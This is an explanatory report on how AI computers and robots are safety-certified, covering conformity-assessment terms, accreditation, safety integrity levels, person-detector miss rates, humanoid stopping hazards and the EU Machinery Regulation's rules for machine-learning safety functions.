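# Independent safety certification of AI hardware and robots

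## Who does what in testing, inspection, certification and accreditation?

In independent safety certification, an organisation other than the maker checks that a product meets stated safety requirements and confirms the result in its own name. Lifts, boilers and electrical goods have been certified this way for generations, but computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) are newer to it. Carmakers, machine builders and robot makers now use such computers for safety functions. A computer may decide, for example, whether a robot brakes for a person in its path, and somebody has to check that it does so reliably. At least one company that sells these computers, the chip maker NVIDIA, also runs an accredited inspection lab for products that its partners build on its platform.

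How far anyone should rely on a check depends first on what sort of check it was. "Tested", "inspected", "certified" and "accredited" mean different things, but sellers use the first three, and occasionally the fourth, interchangeably to describe robots. Calling a robot "accredited" is always a mistake, because only organisations that do the checking can be accredited.

### The four activities

The standard definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish together. Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for any demonstration of whether a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements, including one that shows it does not.

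*Testing* a robot means determining one or more of its characteristics by a set procedure. For a warehouse robot that carries shelves and has to stop before it hits anyone, a laboratory might load the robot to its limit, drive it at full speed towards a dummy and measure how far it travels before it stops. The measured distance is a test result, even if the laboratory adds an opinion on whether it is short enough.

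*Inspection* means examining the robot or its design and determining whether it meets requirements. Checking detailed requirements can be close to ticking off a list, but general requirements, which are common in safety engineering, call for professional judgement. For example, to check that no single fault can disable the brakes, an inspector works through the circuit diagrams, the software design and the maker's analysis of what could fail. Two competent inspectors might well disagree about whether that analysis is complete. A contract can limit an inspection to the examination alone, in which case the report need not include a verdict.

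*Certification* is a third party's formal statement that the robot meets the requirements. The certifier reviews the evidence from tests and inspections and issues the statement if the evidence is sufficient. It may then repeat some of the checks at intervals, which ISO and IEC call surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the robot no longer conforms. A maker's statement that its own robot meets the requirements is a *declaration*, not a certification, even if the two documents look similar.

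*Accreditation* is a third party's formal finding that an assessor (a laboratory, inspection body or certifier) is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities.

Each kind of body has its own standard:

| Activity | Standard for the body that does it | Usual document |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | Test report |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection report or inspection certificate |
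| Product certification | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certificate of conformity |
| Accreditation | ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation certificate with its scope |

The "inspection certificate" in the second row can mislead buyers. An inspection body can issue one after inspecting a robot, without being a certifier or making a separate certification decision.

The four standards cover the competence, methods, records and freedom from pressure of the people and organisations doing the checking. The requirements for the robot itself, such as how it should brake, come from technical standards and from law. Two of the four standards are changing. According to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a guide from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, ISO published a new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 at the end of March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it. ISO/IEC 17065 is under revision, and the European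 draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), was open for public comment until 12 October 2026.

### Who does the checking, and by whose rules

Assessors also differ in their relationship to what they assess. The *first party* is the supplier. ISO and IEC define the term broadly to include designers, owners, investors and promoters. A consultant who works under the supplier's control is also a first party. A *second party* has an interest in the item as a user, such as a buyer. The ISO/IEC definition also includes consumer organisations, and even regulators acting for the public. A *third party* is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the item as a user.

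These labels depend on the particular activity and the object being assessed, so one company can have different labels in different cases. A robot maker acts as first party when it tests its own robot and as second party when it audits its chip supplier's factory. A platform vendor that inspects a customer's robot is harder to classify, because it sold the computer inside but neither made the robot nor intends to use it.

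Certification is by definition done by a third party, so a company cannot certify its own product. DIN, the German standards institute, states this rule for product certification bodies in its summary of ISO/IEC 17065. Any of the three parties can carry out inspection, however, and an inspection body can be accredited even if it belongs to a company with a stake in the items inspected. Accreditation bodies therefore record how independent each inspection body is, using a set of classes. EA, the European association of accreditation bodies, explains that the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 reduced these classes from three (Types A, B and C) to two (Type A and Type non-A).

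Impartiality is different from independence. Impartiality means judging objectively, which every accredited body must do. Independence means that the assessor has no specified ties to the items or parties it assesses, and accredited inspection bodies may have different degrees of it.

A certification *scheme* is a set of rules that sets out which products it covers, which requirements they must meet and how assessors determine whether they do. The *scheme owner* writes and maintains those rules. It can be a government, a trade association or a group of assessors, and ISO and IEC also allow a single certifier to own the scheme that it operates. A competent certifier can still apply a weak scheme, so the choice of scheme matters.

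### What an accreditation attests

Every accreditation has a scope, a public list of the activities, requirements and methods it covers. ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from the former world association of laboratory accreditation bodies, lists what an inspection body has to define: the categories of product or installation it inspects, the stage at which it inspects them and, where applicable, the regulations or standards it inspects against. A body whose scope covers only finished lifts is therefore not accredited to inspect the design of a mobile robot. Anyone relying on a report needs to know whether the body's scope covers that particular job, not just whether the body is accredited.

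Accreditation attests that the inspection body is competent and impartial for the tasks listed in its scope, not that any product it has inspected is safe. The accreditation body looks at the inspection body's staff, procedures and records, and may watch some inspections. It does not examine the hundreds of items inspected afterwards, and a competent inspector can still miss a fault.

Impartiality is harder to establish than competence. An assessor from the accreditation body can read a policy on conflicts of interest and check records of how staff have applied it, but according to the ILAC guidance, "the existence of such documents may not signal the presence of integrity". That seems right, and it is a reason to treat accreditation as evidence that a body has working safeguards, not as proof that nobody pressured an inspector in a given case.

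Even a faultless inspection shows only that a robot conforms to the requirements. A robot can conform and still be dangerous if whoever wrote the requirements considered standing adults but forgot the worker kneeling to pick up a parcel. ISO and IEC also caution that a statement of conformity does not, by itself, give any contractual or other legal guarantee.

### How one country's accreditation counts in another

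Most accreditation bodies are national, such as UKAS in Britain, DAkkS in Germany, NATA in Australia and ANAB in the United States. Their authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance.

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, with no higher body above them. Peer evaluators examine an accreditation body against ISO/IEC 17011, and regional groups such as EA coordinate the work. A body that passes can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, whose signatories accept each other's accreditations as equivalent.

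Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) now runs this arrangement worldwide. It began full operations on 1 January 2026, replacing ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). According to its launch notice, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), ILAC's arrangement covered testing, calibration and inspection, and IAF's covered certification. Global ACI still grants recognition separately for each activity. When the German body DAkkS joined in September 2026, Global ACI (2026) listed testing, inspection and product certification separately among the activities for which it recognised DAkkS.

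Recognition arrangements between accreditation bodies should save a robot maker from paying for the same inspection again in every country where it sells. EA says its European arrangement removes the need to re-test, re-inspect or re-certify goods in each importing country. ILAC's slogan was "accredited once, accepted everywhere", which ILAC itself called a goal. An arrangement commits only the accreditation bodies that signed it, so a regulator or buyer can ask for something else unless a law or contract provides otherwise.

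This is why Global ACI wrote to regulators in April 2026. Its letter, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), offers a model clause for laws, purchasing documents and scheme rules. The clause calls for results and certificates from bodies accredited by a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". Without the words about standard and scope, the lift inspector's report on a robot would meet the clause's requirements.

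A mark on the report or certificate shows that a peer-evaluated accreditation body has found the issuer competent for this kind of work. UKAS, for example, lets inspection bodies and laboratories use the ILAC mark only with the UKAS accreditation symbol, according to its *Customer area*. ILAC and the IAF stopped operating at the start of 2026, but their marks remain valid, and the replacement mark has had to wait for trademark registrations, as NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) reported in August. Global ACI's *Newsletter* of November 2026 gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for launching the new mark. Global ACI expects the old marks to disappear by 1 January 2029, or later if necessary.

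### One robot's way through the chain

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot has decided to get outside certification, which the law may or may not require, depending on the product and the country. The details vary by scheme, but a typical process is as follows.

The chip maker sells a processor with safety features and issues a safety manual, which states the conditions under which the chip's safety claims hold. These conditions may include a temperature limit or a self-test that has to run at every start. The chip maker pays for its own testing, and for a certificate on the chip if it wants one, and recovers the cost in the chip's price.

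A module maker puts the processor on a board with memory and a power supply. It must follow the chip maker's conditions, and it issues its own safety manual for the finished module, which usually adds further conditions. It too pays for its assessment and passes on the cost.

The robot maker connects the module to sensors and brakes and writes the software that determines when the robot stops. It draws up the technical file, which contains the design documents, risk assessment and test results for the whole robot, and signs a declaration that the robot conforms. It also hires and pays the outside assessors.

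The inspection body examines the file and perhaps a sample robot. Much of its work is checking whether one company's product works with another's as required, for instance whether the robot's software runs the self-test specified in the chip's safety manual. It issues an inspection report to the robot maker, which pays the fee.

The certifier reviews that report together with the test reports, makes its decision and issues the certificate. The robot maker pays again for the initial decision and for any later surveillance. In some schemes the certifier also does the inspection and sends a single bill. Payment by the robot maker does not make either assessor a first party, because the ISO/IEC definition depends on control and user interest. ISO and IEC also warn against confusing the three parties with the parties to a contract. Whether the fee affects an assessor's judgement is a separate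 question.

The accreditation body assesses the inspection body against ISO/IEC 17020 and the certifier against ISO/IEC 17065 before either works on the robot, and may never see the robot itself. It issues each of them an accreditation certificate with a scope. They pay its fees and eventually pass the cost on to the robot maker.

The regulator, which is mostly publicly funded, sets the legal requirements and decides what evidence will satisfy them. It usually issues no document about a particular robot. If it gets involved, it does so later, by requesting the technical file after an accident or ordering unsafe machines off the market.

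The last party is the employer who runs the warehouse. The employer pays a share of all the earlier fees through the purchase price, and can make an accredited certificate a condition of the purchase. It still has to produce its own risk assessment for the site, because the certificate covers the robot as the maker specified it. If the warehouse manager loads the shelves beyond the stated weight, or sends the robot down a ramp that the maker didn't allow for, the stopping distance in the test report no longer applies.

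## What is there to certify in an AI computer or a robot?

The chip maker is at the start of the warehouse robot's supply chain, and it usually wants a certificate before it knows which machine its chip will go into. But a chip's safety depends on its use. A wrong result from a processor can kill someone if the processor controls a car's brakes, but harms nobody if it only dims the cabin lights. Whoever certifies the chip therefore has to assume a use for it.

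### Certifying a chip for an assumed machine

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, allows this under the name *safety element out of context*. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly or failing safely. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, describes such an element as safety-related but "not developed in the context of a specific item", where an item is a system in a particular vehicle.

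A carmaker normally works out what could go wrong, for instance that the brakes fail to respond, then sets a safety goal and divides the resulting requirements among the parts. Michael Frese of the chip maker Renesas explains in Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* that a chip maker can't set the safety goals itself. The carmaker or its direct supplier has to define them, "because we are not delivering the full system requirements". The chip maker instead assumes a plausible system, such as emergency braking, and writes down what that system would require of the chip. It designs and tests the chip to meet those requirements, and an assessor certifies the chip against them. Renesas also checks its assumptions with customers at the start of development.

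The assumptions then have to reach whoever builds the chip into a product. Intertek's *Exploring safety elements out of context* (2026), a certifier's guide, lists what should come with the chip: the assumed conditions of use and environment, the safety requirements, the analyses of possible failures, the evidence that the chip meets its requirements, and the safety manual. Microchip requires integrators to fulfil every assumption of use listed in its manual. Suppose one assumption is that a separate watchdog circuit resets the chip whenever it hangs. If the module maker leaves out the watchdog, the chip's certificate is still genuine, but it no longer supports any claim about the module.

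Certification can even begin before a chip exists. In 2025 SGS-TÜV Saar certified the D45-SE, a processor core that Andes Technology licenses to chip makers, to the highest automotive safety level (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026, *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*). A duplicate core runs in *lockstep* with it, executing the same instructions, and a circuit raises an alarm if their results differ.

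### What the integrity levels measure

The "highest automotive level" is ASIL D. ISO 26262 ranks safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D for the most serious risks. Robots and factory machines mostly use the safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4) in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, and the performance levels (PL a to e) in ISO 13849, the standard for machine controls.

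A level on any of these scales belongs to a safety function, such as braking when a person is within two metres. It combines a numerical limit on random hardware failures with a set of working methods meant to prevent design mistakes, such as software bugs, whose number nobody knows in advance. These are the hardware figures for the levels that matter most here:

| Level | Dangerous hardware failures per hour | Other hardware targets |
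|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | single-point fault metric at least 90%, latent fault metric at least 60% |
| ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ (10 FIT) | single-point fault metric at least 99%, latent fault metric at least 90% |
| SIL 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | minimum safe failure fraction, which depends on redundancy |
| SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | the same, but stricter |
| PL d | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | rules on architecture and diagnostics |

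One FIT ("failure in time") is one failure in a billion hours. The *single-point fault metric* is the percentage of the safety-related failure rate that comes from faults that cannot defeat the safety function on their own. The *latent fault metric* deals with hidden faults, such as a dead monitoring circuit, that do harm only in combination with a second fault. The failure-rate limit is a requirement for ASIL C and D but only a recommendation for ASIL B, according to *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine).

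The SIL scale also keeps a good average from hiding a weak design. According to Pilz's *IEC 62061*, which covers the machinery version of the SIL rules, at least 90% of a SIL 2 function's failures must be safe or detected if a single fault can disable the function. The minimum drops to 60% if the hardware can tolerate one fault.

One figure is not enough to judge a chip's safety. Texas Instruments (2021) published an analysis of a chip that connects a car's computers to its data network. Under the stated assumptions, the chip's safety-related parts fail at a rate of 19.08 FIT, and its single-point fault metric is 80.75%. That leaves 19.25% of 19.08, or 3.67 FIT, as the rate of failures that could violate a safety goal. This rate is well under the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D, but the 80.75% falls short even of the 90% for ASIL B. The two results can be reconciled because the targets apply to the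 whole system, and another component may catch some of the faults that this chip lets through, for example by checking each message it receives. Such a check must be designed, and its presence must be verified.

### Adding up a safety function

The hourly limits, too, cover the entire safety function, from sensor to brake, so every component in it needs a failure estimate, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains. Take the warehouse robot's braking function, with invented figures. The sensor has a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the computer 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the actuator that applies the brake 3 × 10⁻⁷. If any one of these failures is enough to defeat the function, the rates add:

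(2 + 1 + 3) × 10⁻⁷ = 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is within the bands for SIL 2 and PL d but outside the band for SIL 3. A better computer would barely help, because even one that never failed would leave 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the function would still be SIL 2. A seller can therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer in a robot whose braking function reaches only SIL 2.

Designers also work backwards from the limit, dividing it among the parts. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit whose maker states a failure rate of 3 FIT. In an ASIL D system, that unit uses 3 of the 10 FIT allowed, leaving 7 for everything else.

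A rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 1.7 million hours, or 190 years of continuous running. A fleet of 1,000 such robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would have two or three a year. The rate doesn't account for whether anyone is in the way when a failure happens.

### Missing a person when nothing is broken

The person detector, a neural network that picks out people in the camera image, can also fail. If it misses 1 approach in 10,000 and people approach the robot 20 times an hour, it misses 20 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻³ approaches per hour, or one every 500 hours. That is more than 3,000 times the hardware failure rate just calculated.

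The hardware certificate has no bearing on this figure because it rests on an analysis of component failures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers take component failure rates from databases and experience, work out how failures combine, and compare the result with the limit for the ASIL. If a detector overlooks a worker in dark overalls in front of a dark shelf, the error does not show up in that analysis, because every transistor has worked as designed. Lockstep does not help either, because both cores compute the same wrong answer and the comparison circuit detects no difference.

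It would be just as wrong to read 2 × 10⁻³ as a rate of injuries. The robot may be standing still or heading somewhere else, the person may step aside, and a laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive bumper may stop the robot anyway. Suppose that the robot is on course to hit the person in 5% of misses, that the other safeguards fail in 1% of those cases, and that 20% of the resulting collisions cause an injury. Then the injury rate is

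2 × 10⁻³ × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

But each factor needs its own evidence, and most of them depend on the robot or the warehouse, neither of which the chip maker has seen. The 1% figure is the least reliable because it holds only if the scanner's failures are largely independent of the camera's, and a cloud of dust can blind both at once.

### What the AI safety standards ask for

Carmakers ran into this problem before robot makers did, and they addressed it with ISO 21448. The standard covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. The developer has to look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as low sun or a half-hidden person, then improve the design or restrict where the system operates.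 It also has to test the system in known situations and search for unknown ones. Finally, it has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

An average miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore not enough evidence for the person detector. If kneeling workers account for 1 in 1,000 approaches and all of the misses, the detector misses 1 in 10 kneeling workers.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) is a case study of AI that estimates a car battery's charge. In it, the AI model gets its own safety requirements under ISO/PAS 8800, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete system and its conventional parts, including ordinary software around the model. ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on the choice of AI technology, data, and verification and validation. An assessor of the person detector would want to know, among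 other things, how many kneeling workers were in the training images and whether the test images came from different warehouses.

There is less guidance outside the car industry. Technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for designing safety functions. These differences greatly affect the cost of certification. If a conventional laser scanner can cut power to the wheels regardless of the AI's output, the assessor can concentrate on the scanner and its wiring, but if the neural network is itself the safety function, the assessor must assess the network.

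TR 5469 describes methods and risk factors but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have one part with requirements and two with guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC's timetable, voting on the committee draft of the examples ended on 11 April 2026, and further stages remain before publication.

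UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, chiefly self-driving vehicles, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe in its intended use. Each step needs evidence, and measurements in service must check whether the argument still holds. The standard includes long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the developer must either address or explain why they don't apply, but it leaves the choice of technology and most design methods to the developer.

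None of these documents sets a maximum rate at which a detector may miss a person. That is probably unavoidable, since a rate that is tolerable for a slow robot with soft covers would be too high for a fast truck. The developer therefore proposes a rate, and the assessor judges the argument for it. Two products can conform to the same standard with very different miss rates, so a buyer needs to know a product's miss rate as well as whether it is certified.

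### Robots that cannot simply stop

Industrial robots have had safety standards for much longer than AI has. ISO (2025) published the third edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot itself, in February 2025. Part 2 covers the robot's integration into a workplace, and since 2025 it has included limits on contact force and pressure for robots that share a space with people. According to Prather and Keller (2025) in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, ISO 10218 requires PL d, or SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault, for typical high-risk safety functions.

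A robot arm bolted to the floor usually meets such a requirement by stopping. When a sensor detects a person, the brakes lock the joints and hold the arm in place. If the computer fails, cutting the power has much the same effect.

Safety standards commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but a two-legged humanoid has to keep balancing to stay upright. Prather and Keller point out that locking its joints or switching it off may make it topple, and that even a locked pose must count as unstable. The humanoids in their survey average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight, so one that shuts down because somebody has come near could fall on that person. A robot stopping in mid-stride may also have to put a foot down or swing an arm to keep its balance, and could hit someone while doing so.

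This also undermines some of the arithmetic above. Detected faults improve a system's hardware metrics, on the assumption that the system can then go to a safe state. In a walking humanoid, the balance controller, its sensors and its power supply must keep working after the fault, at least until the robot is stable. Balance is therefore part of the safety function, and Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor way to express it. Whether a robot recovers from a shove depends on its posture, the floor and the strength of the shove, and it can fall even when every component is working.

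In an emergency stop, Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit keeps power in its motors until it can halt without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The newer Digit 5 can stop or sit down when people are near, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting down sounds like a better safe state than standing still, although the robot needs time and a clear patch of floor to do it. Agility designed the Digit 5 to work without the physical barriers that earlier models required, but the company's announcement is not enough to establish whether the robot achieves this.

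An assessor has no finished international standard for judging a balancing robot used in industry. A proposal for a new standard from BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not apply in industry. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. As of June 2026, ISO had sent out a committee draft for consultation. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, on legs or wheels, in workplaces closed to the public. It leaves out homes, shops and hospitals, and a separate Part 2 will deal with integration. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the drafting, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and describes a three-year timetable, which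 points to publication in 2028.

China has moved faster. Its market regulator approved six national standards for humanoid robots in 2026, including one on how the robots perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (October 2026). The standards are voluntary, as their "GB/T" label indicates.

### What each method of checking can find

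Standards say what to show. How well an assessor can establish it depends on the method, and the four main ones find different faults.

| Method | Can reveal | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | forgotten hazards, unmet conditions of use, wrong calculations, missing tests | whether the product matches its documents |
| Fault injection | hardware faults that the diagnostics fail to catch | errors made by healthy hardware |
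| Physical testing | actual stopping distances, contact forces and falls | rare events and untried conditions |
| Field data | combinations of events that nobody foresaw | risks of a new design or a new place of use |

*Document review* is relatively inexpensive because it can begin before the robot is built, when mistakes cost little to correct. It is also well suited to checking the chain of safety manuals. For example, a reviewer can see that the robot's software design leaves out the chip's start-up self-test. A crash test would be unlikely to show this, since the self-test matters only once something has broken. But the reviewer relies on the maker's account of the product. If the design document includes the self-test and a programmer later switched it off to shorten the start-up, the documents will show no problem. The same is true if a test report omits failed runs. NVIDIA's inspection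 lab uses document review. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) lists "review of documentation" as the procedure in every line of the lab's scope.

*Fault injection* means causing faults on purpose, usually in a simulation of the chip, to see whether its safety mechanisms detect them. It tests the percentages in the maker's analysis. A conference presentation, *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms*, uses a small 16-entry memory buffer as its example. Error-correcting codes catch an estimated 99.9% of the faults in the memory cells, but the control logic and the working part of the decoder have no protection, so the single-point fault metric for the whole buffer is only 85.35%. The analysis includes more than 11,000 possible faults for this circuit alone. Andreasyan and colleagues call exhaustive campaigns on complex automotive chips prohibitively expensive, so engineers inject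 a sample of faults and have to justify their choice. Even a campaign that covered every fault would miss failures that occur when the hardware is working correctly, such as a robot not detecting a worker in dark overalls.

*Physical testing* puts the robot in front of people or dummies and measures what the finished machine does, even if its documentation describes something else. But it is poor at finding rare failures. A detector that misses 1 approach in 10,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test approaches without a miss. Detecting all 1,000 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Testers can do better by concentrating on difficult cases, such as kneeling workers and bad light, if they know which cases are difficult.

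Testers also lack agreed methods for humanoids. Prather and Keller found no published standard test made specifically for these robots, although they think many of the 20 or more tests for emergency-response robots would apply to humanoids too. A maker's demonstration can't replace such tests because, as Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, it shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions, and the robot's safety depends on what it does in rare and messy ones.

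*Field data* does contain the rare events, if the robots run for long enough and somebody records the near misses. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal. That is a lot for humanoids. Yet even with no dangerous failures, those hours would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, some 46 times the upper limit for SIL 2. Reaching that limit on field data alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Agility's earlier Digit robots also worked behind barriers, so most of their hours provide little evidence about what happens when a person walks up to one. Makers also keep changing the software. Andreasyan and colleagues list the checks that a car needs again after each update, from validation to the evidence file, and a robot's count of hours in effect restarts when it gets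 a newly trained person detector.

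## Who may assess a robot or an AI computer, and when is an outside assessor compulsory?

The law leaves the assessment of most robots and AI computers to their makers. In the European Union, the maker of the warehouse robot can normally examine the design, run the tests and sign the declaration itself. In the United States, no federal safety agency has to approve the robot before it goes on sale. An outside assessor is compulsory only for particular products and hazards. The most important case for AI begins on 20 January 2027, when EU law will require an outside assessor for some safety functions that use machine learning.

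### Which machines need an outside assessor in the EU

The requirement comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive that has no category for machine learning. It covers factory machines, mobile robots and humanoids, but not cars, military machines or machines built for temporary use in a research laboratory.

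How much outside checking a product needs depends on Annex I, a two-part list that includes chainsaws, bandsaws and vehicle lifts, but not robots as such. If a product is not listed, its maker uses *internal production control*. The maker compiles the technical file, checks conformity itself and applies the CE marking, which indicates that the product meets EU requirements.

For the six categories in Part A, the maker must use a third-party assessor, as the European Parliament's summary of the law confirms. This assessor is called a *notified body*, and a member state designates it for the task. Two of the six categories concern AI. Item 5 covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and item 6 covers machinery with such a system built in. In this law, a safety component is a part or a piece of software that performs a safety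 function and goes on the market separately. The warehouse robot's person detector might therefore come under item 5 if a supplier sells it to robot makers, or under item 6 if the robot maker develops it in-house.

Under item 6, the notified body assesses only the learning system. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the notified bodies' shared guidance, confirm this reading. A notified body can therefore pass the detector even if nobody outside the company has examined the brakes. The robot's CE marking must still carry the notified body's identification number, so a buyer could easily assume that an outsider examined the whole robot.

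A robot maker can also avoid item 6 by buying its detector, because the item excludes learning systems that are already on the market separately. The supplier then has the notified body assess the detector under item 5, and the robot maker assesses the rest itself. But the supplier may know as little about the finished robot as a chip maker does, so the detector's certificate will depend on assumptions about where the camera is mounted and how fast the robot moves.

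The rules for Part B of the list are less strict. Its 19 categories include devices that detect people (item 15) and "logic units to ensure safety functions" (item 17). An AI computer could count as a logic unit if the vendor sells it specifically to run safety functions, but a general-purpose computer would not. The maker can assess a Part B product alone only if the product follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant legal requirements for its category. Otherwise, the maker needs a notified body. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has formally referenced as a way to meet the law.

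### What "self-evolving" means

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025) points out in a blog post that the phrase might cover only systems that keep learning after they enter service, or also models whose parameters change during training and then stay fixed. Most machine learning models in use are fixed after training.

The wording favours the narrow reading. A network with frozen parameters does not evolve in any ordinary sense. The Regulation's general principles also require makers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, and that phrase would not naturally describe training that ended before the sale.

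The purpose of the list suggests that items 5 and 6 also cover safety functions that do not keep learning in use. A category of serious risk goes into Part A if, among other possible reasons, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both are true of a person detector whose parameters are fixed. TÜV AI.Lab (2026) lists the traits that distinguish AI systems, including strong dependence on training data, limited predictability, poor explainability, and the ability to learn and adapt. A fixed network lacks only the last. The narrow reading would also leave items 5 and 6 covering almost nothing, because few makers would let a safety function keep changing itself around people.

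The broad reading therefore seems safer for a maker to plan on, though a court could well decide otherwise. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation with a chapter on AI, but it will not be binding. The table shows how much difference the choice of reading makes.

| What the maker sells in the EU | Category | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Separate person detector that keeps learning | Part A, item 5 | compulsory |
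| Robot with its own detector that keeps learning | Part A, item 6 | compulsory, for the detector only |
| Separate person detector, fixed after training | broad reading: Part A, item 5; narrow reading: Part B, item 15 | compulsory under Part A; under Part B, compulsory unless harmonised standards cover everything |
| Robot with its own detector, fixed after training | broad reading: Part A, item 6; narrow reading: not on the list | compulsory for the detector, or not needed at all |
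| AI computer sold as a safety logic unit | Part B, item 17 | compulsory unless harmonised standards cover everything |

The choice of reading matters most to a robot maker that trains its own detector, because on the narrow reading it needs no outside assessor. A company that sells the detector separately will probably need a notified body on either reading, because the standards are not ready. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) records that a standards committee chairman asked whether makers of Part B products would be exempt if their standards came late. The Commission answered that the law did not allow it. At the same meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI.

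A year later, the Commission had nearly finished comparing some 670 existing standards with the new law. It planned to restrict its reference to any standard that fell short, for example on AI safety, according to the draft minutes of an April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (European Commission, 2026). A conventional laser scanner may therefore regain the self-assessment route well before a camera with a neural network does.

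The Commission can also change the list, for instance by adding humanoids. It has to weigh the probability and severity of harm, using accident data from the member states. In April 2026 its contractor reported that national data were inconsistent and lacked detail. Few humanoids have worked near people, so accident data could hardly justify listing them yet. Uncertainty about how to assess their risks would be a better reason, and the Regulation allows the Commission to consider it.

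### How a notified body assesses a learning system

A maker that needs a notified body can choose among three procedures. In *type-examination*, the notified body examines and certifies the design, and the maker then checks that each unit matches it. Under *full quality assurance*, the notified body approves and monitors the maker's system for designing, building and testing its products. In *unit verification*, the notified body examines every machine individually, which suits a one-off production line but is hardly practical for a fleet of robots.

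Frequent software changes make this choice harder. A type-examination certificate covers the version the notified body examined, so the maker has to report any change that might affect conformity, such as a newly trained person detector. A company that retrains its detector every month might prefer full quality assurance. The drawback is that the notified body then relies more on the maker's own tests of each version.

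Type-examination certificates last at most five years from the date of issue, including those that notified bodies can already issue for use from 20 January 2027. Certificates under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but their holders must meet any new requirements that apply to their products. The European Commission told the expert group that these holders can obtain a supplementary certificate covering only AI safety, only cybersecurity or both.

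### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally also have applied to these machines. Under the Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, check their own conformity, without an outside assessor. For high-risk AI inside a regulated product, the Act uses the assessment procedure in the law that covers the product, and any notified body involved also checks the AI requirements.

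In April 2025, Ireland asked the European Commission whether a machine with AI would need two notified bodies, and the Commission had no definitive answer. The notified bodies later agreed on guidance that allows a machinery body to assess AI without a full designation under the AI Act, provided that it meets some of the Act's requirements for notified bodies, including having staff who know the relevant AI systems and data.

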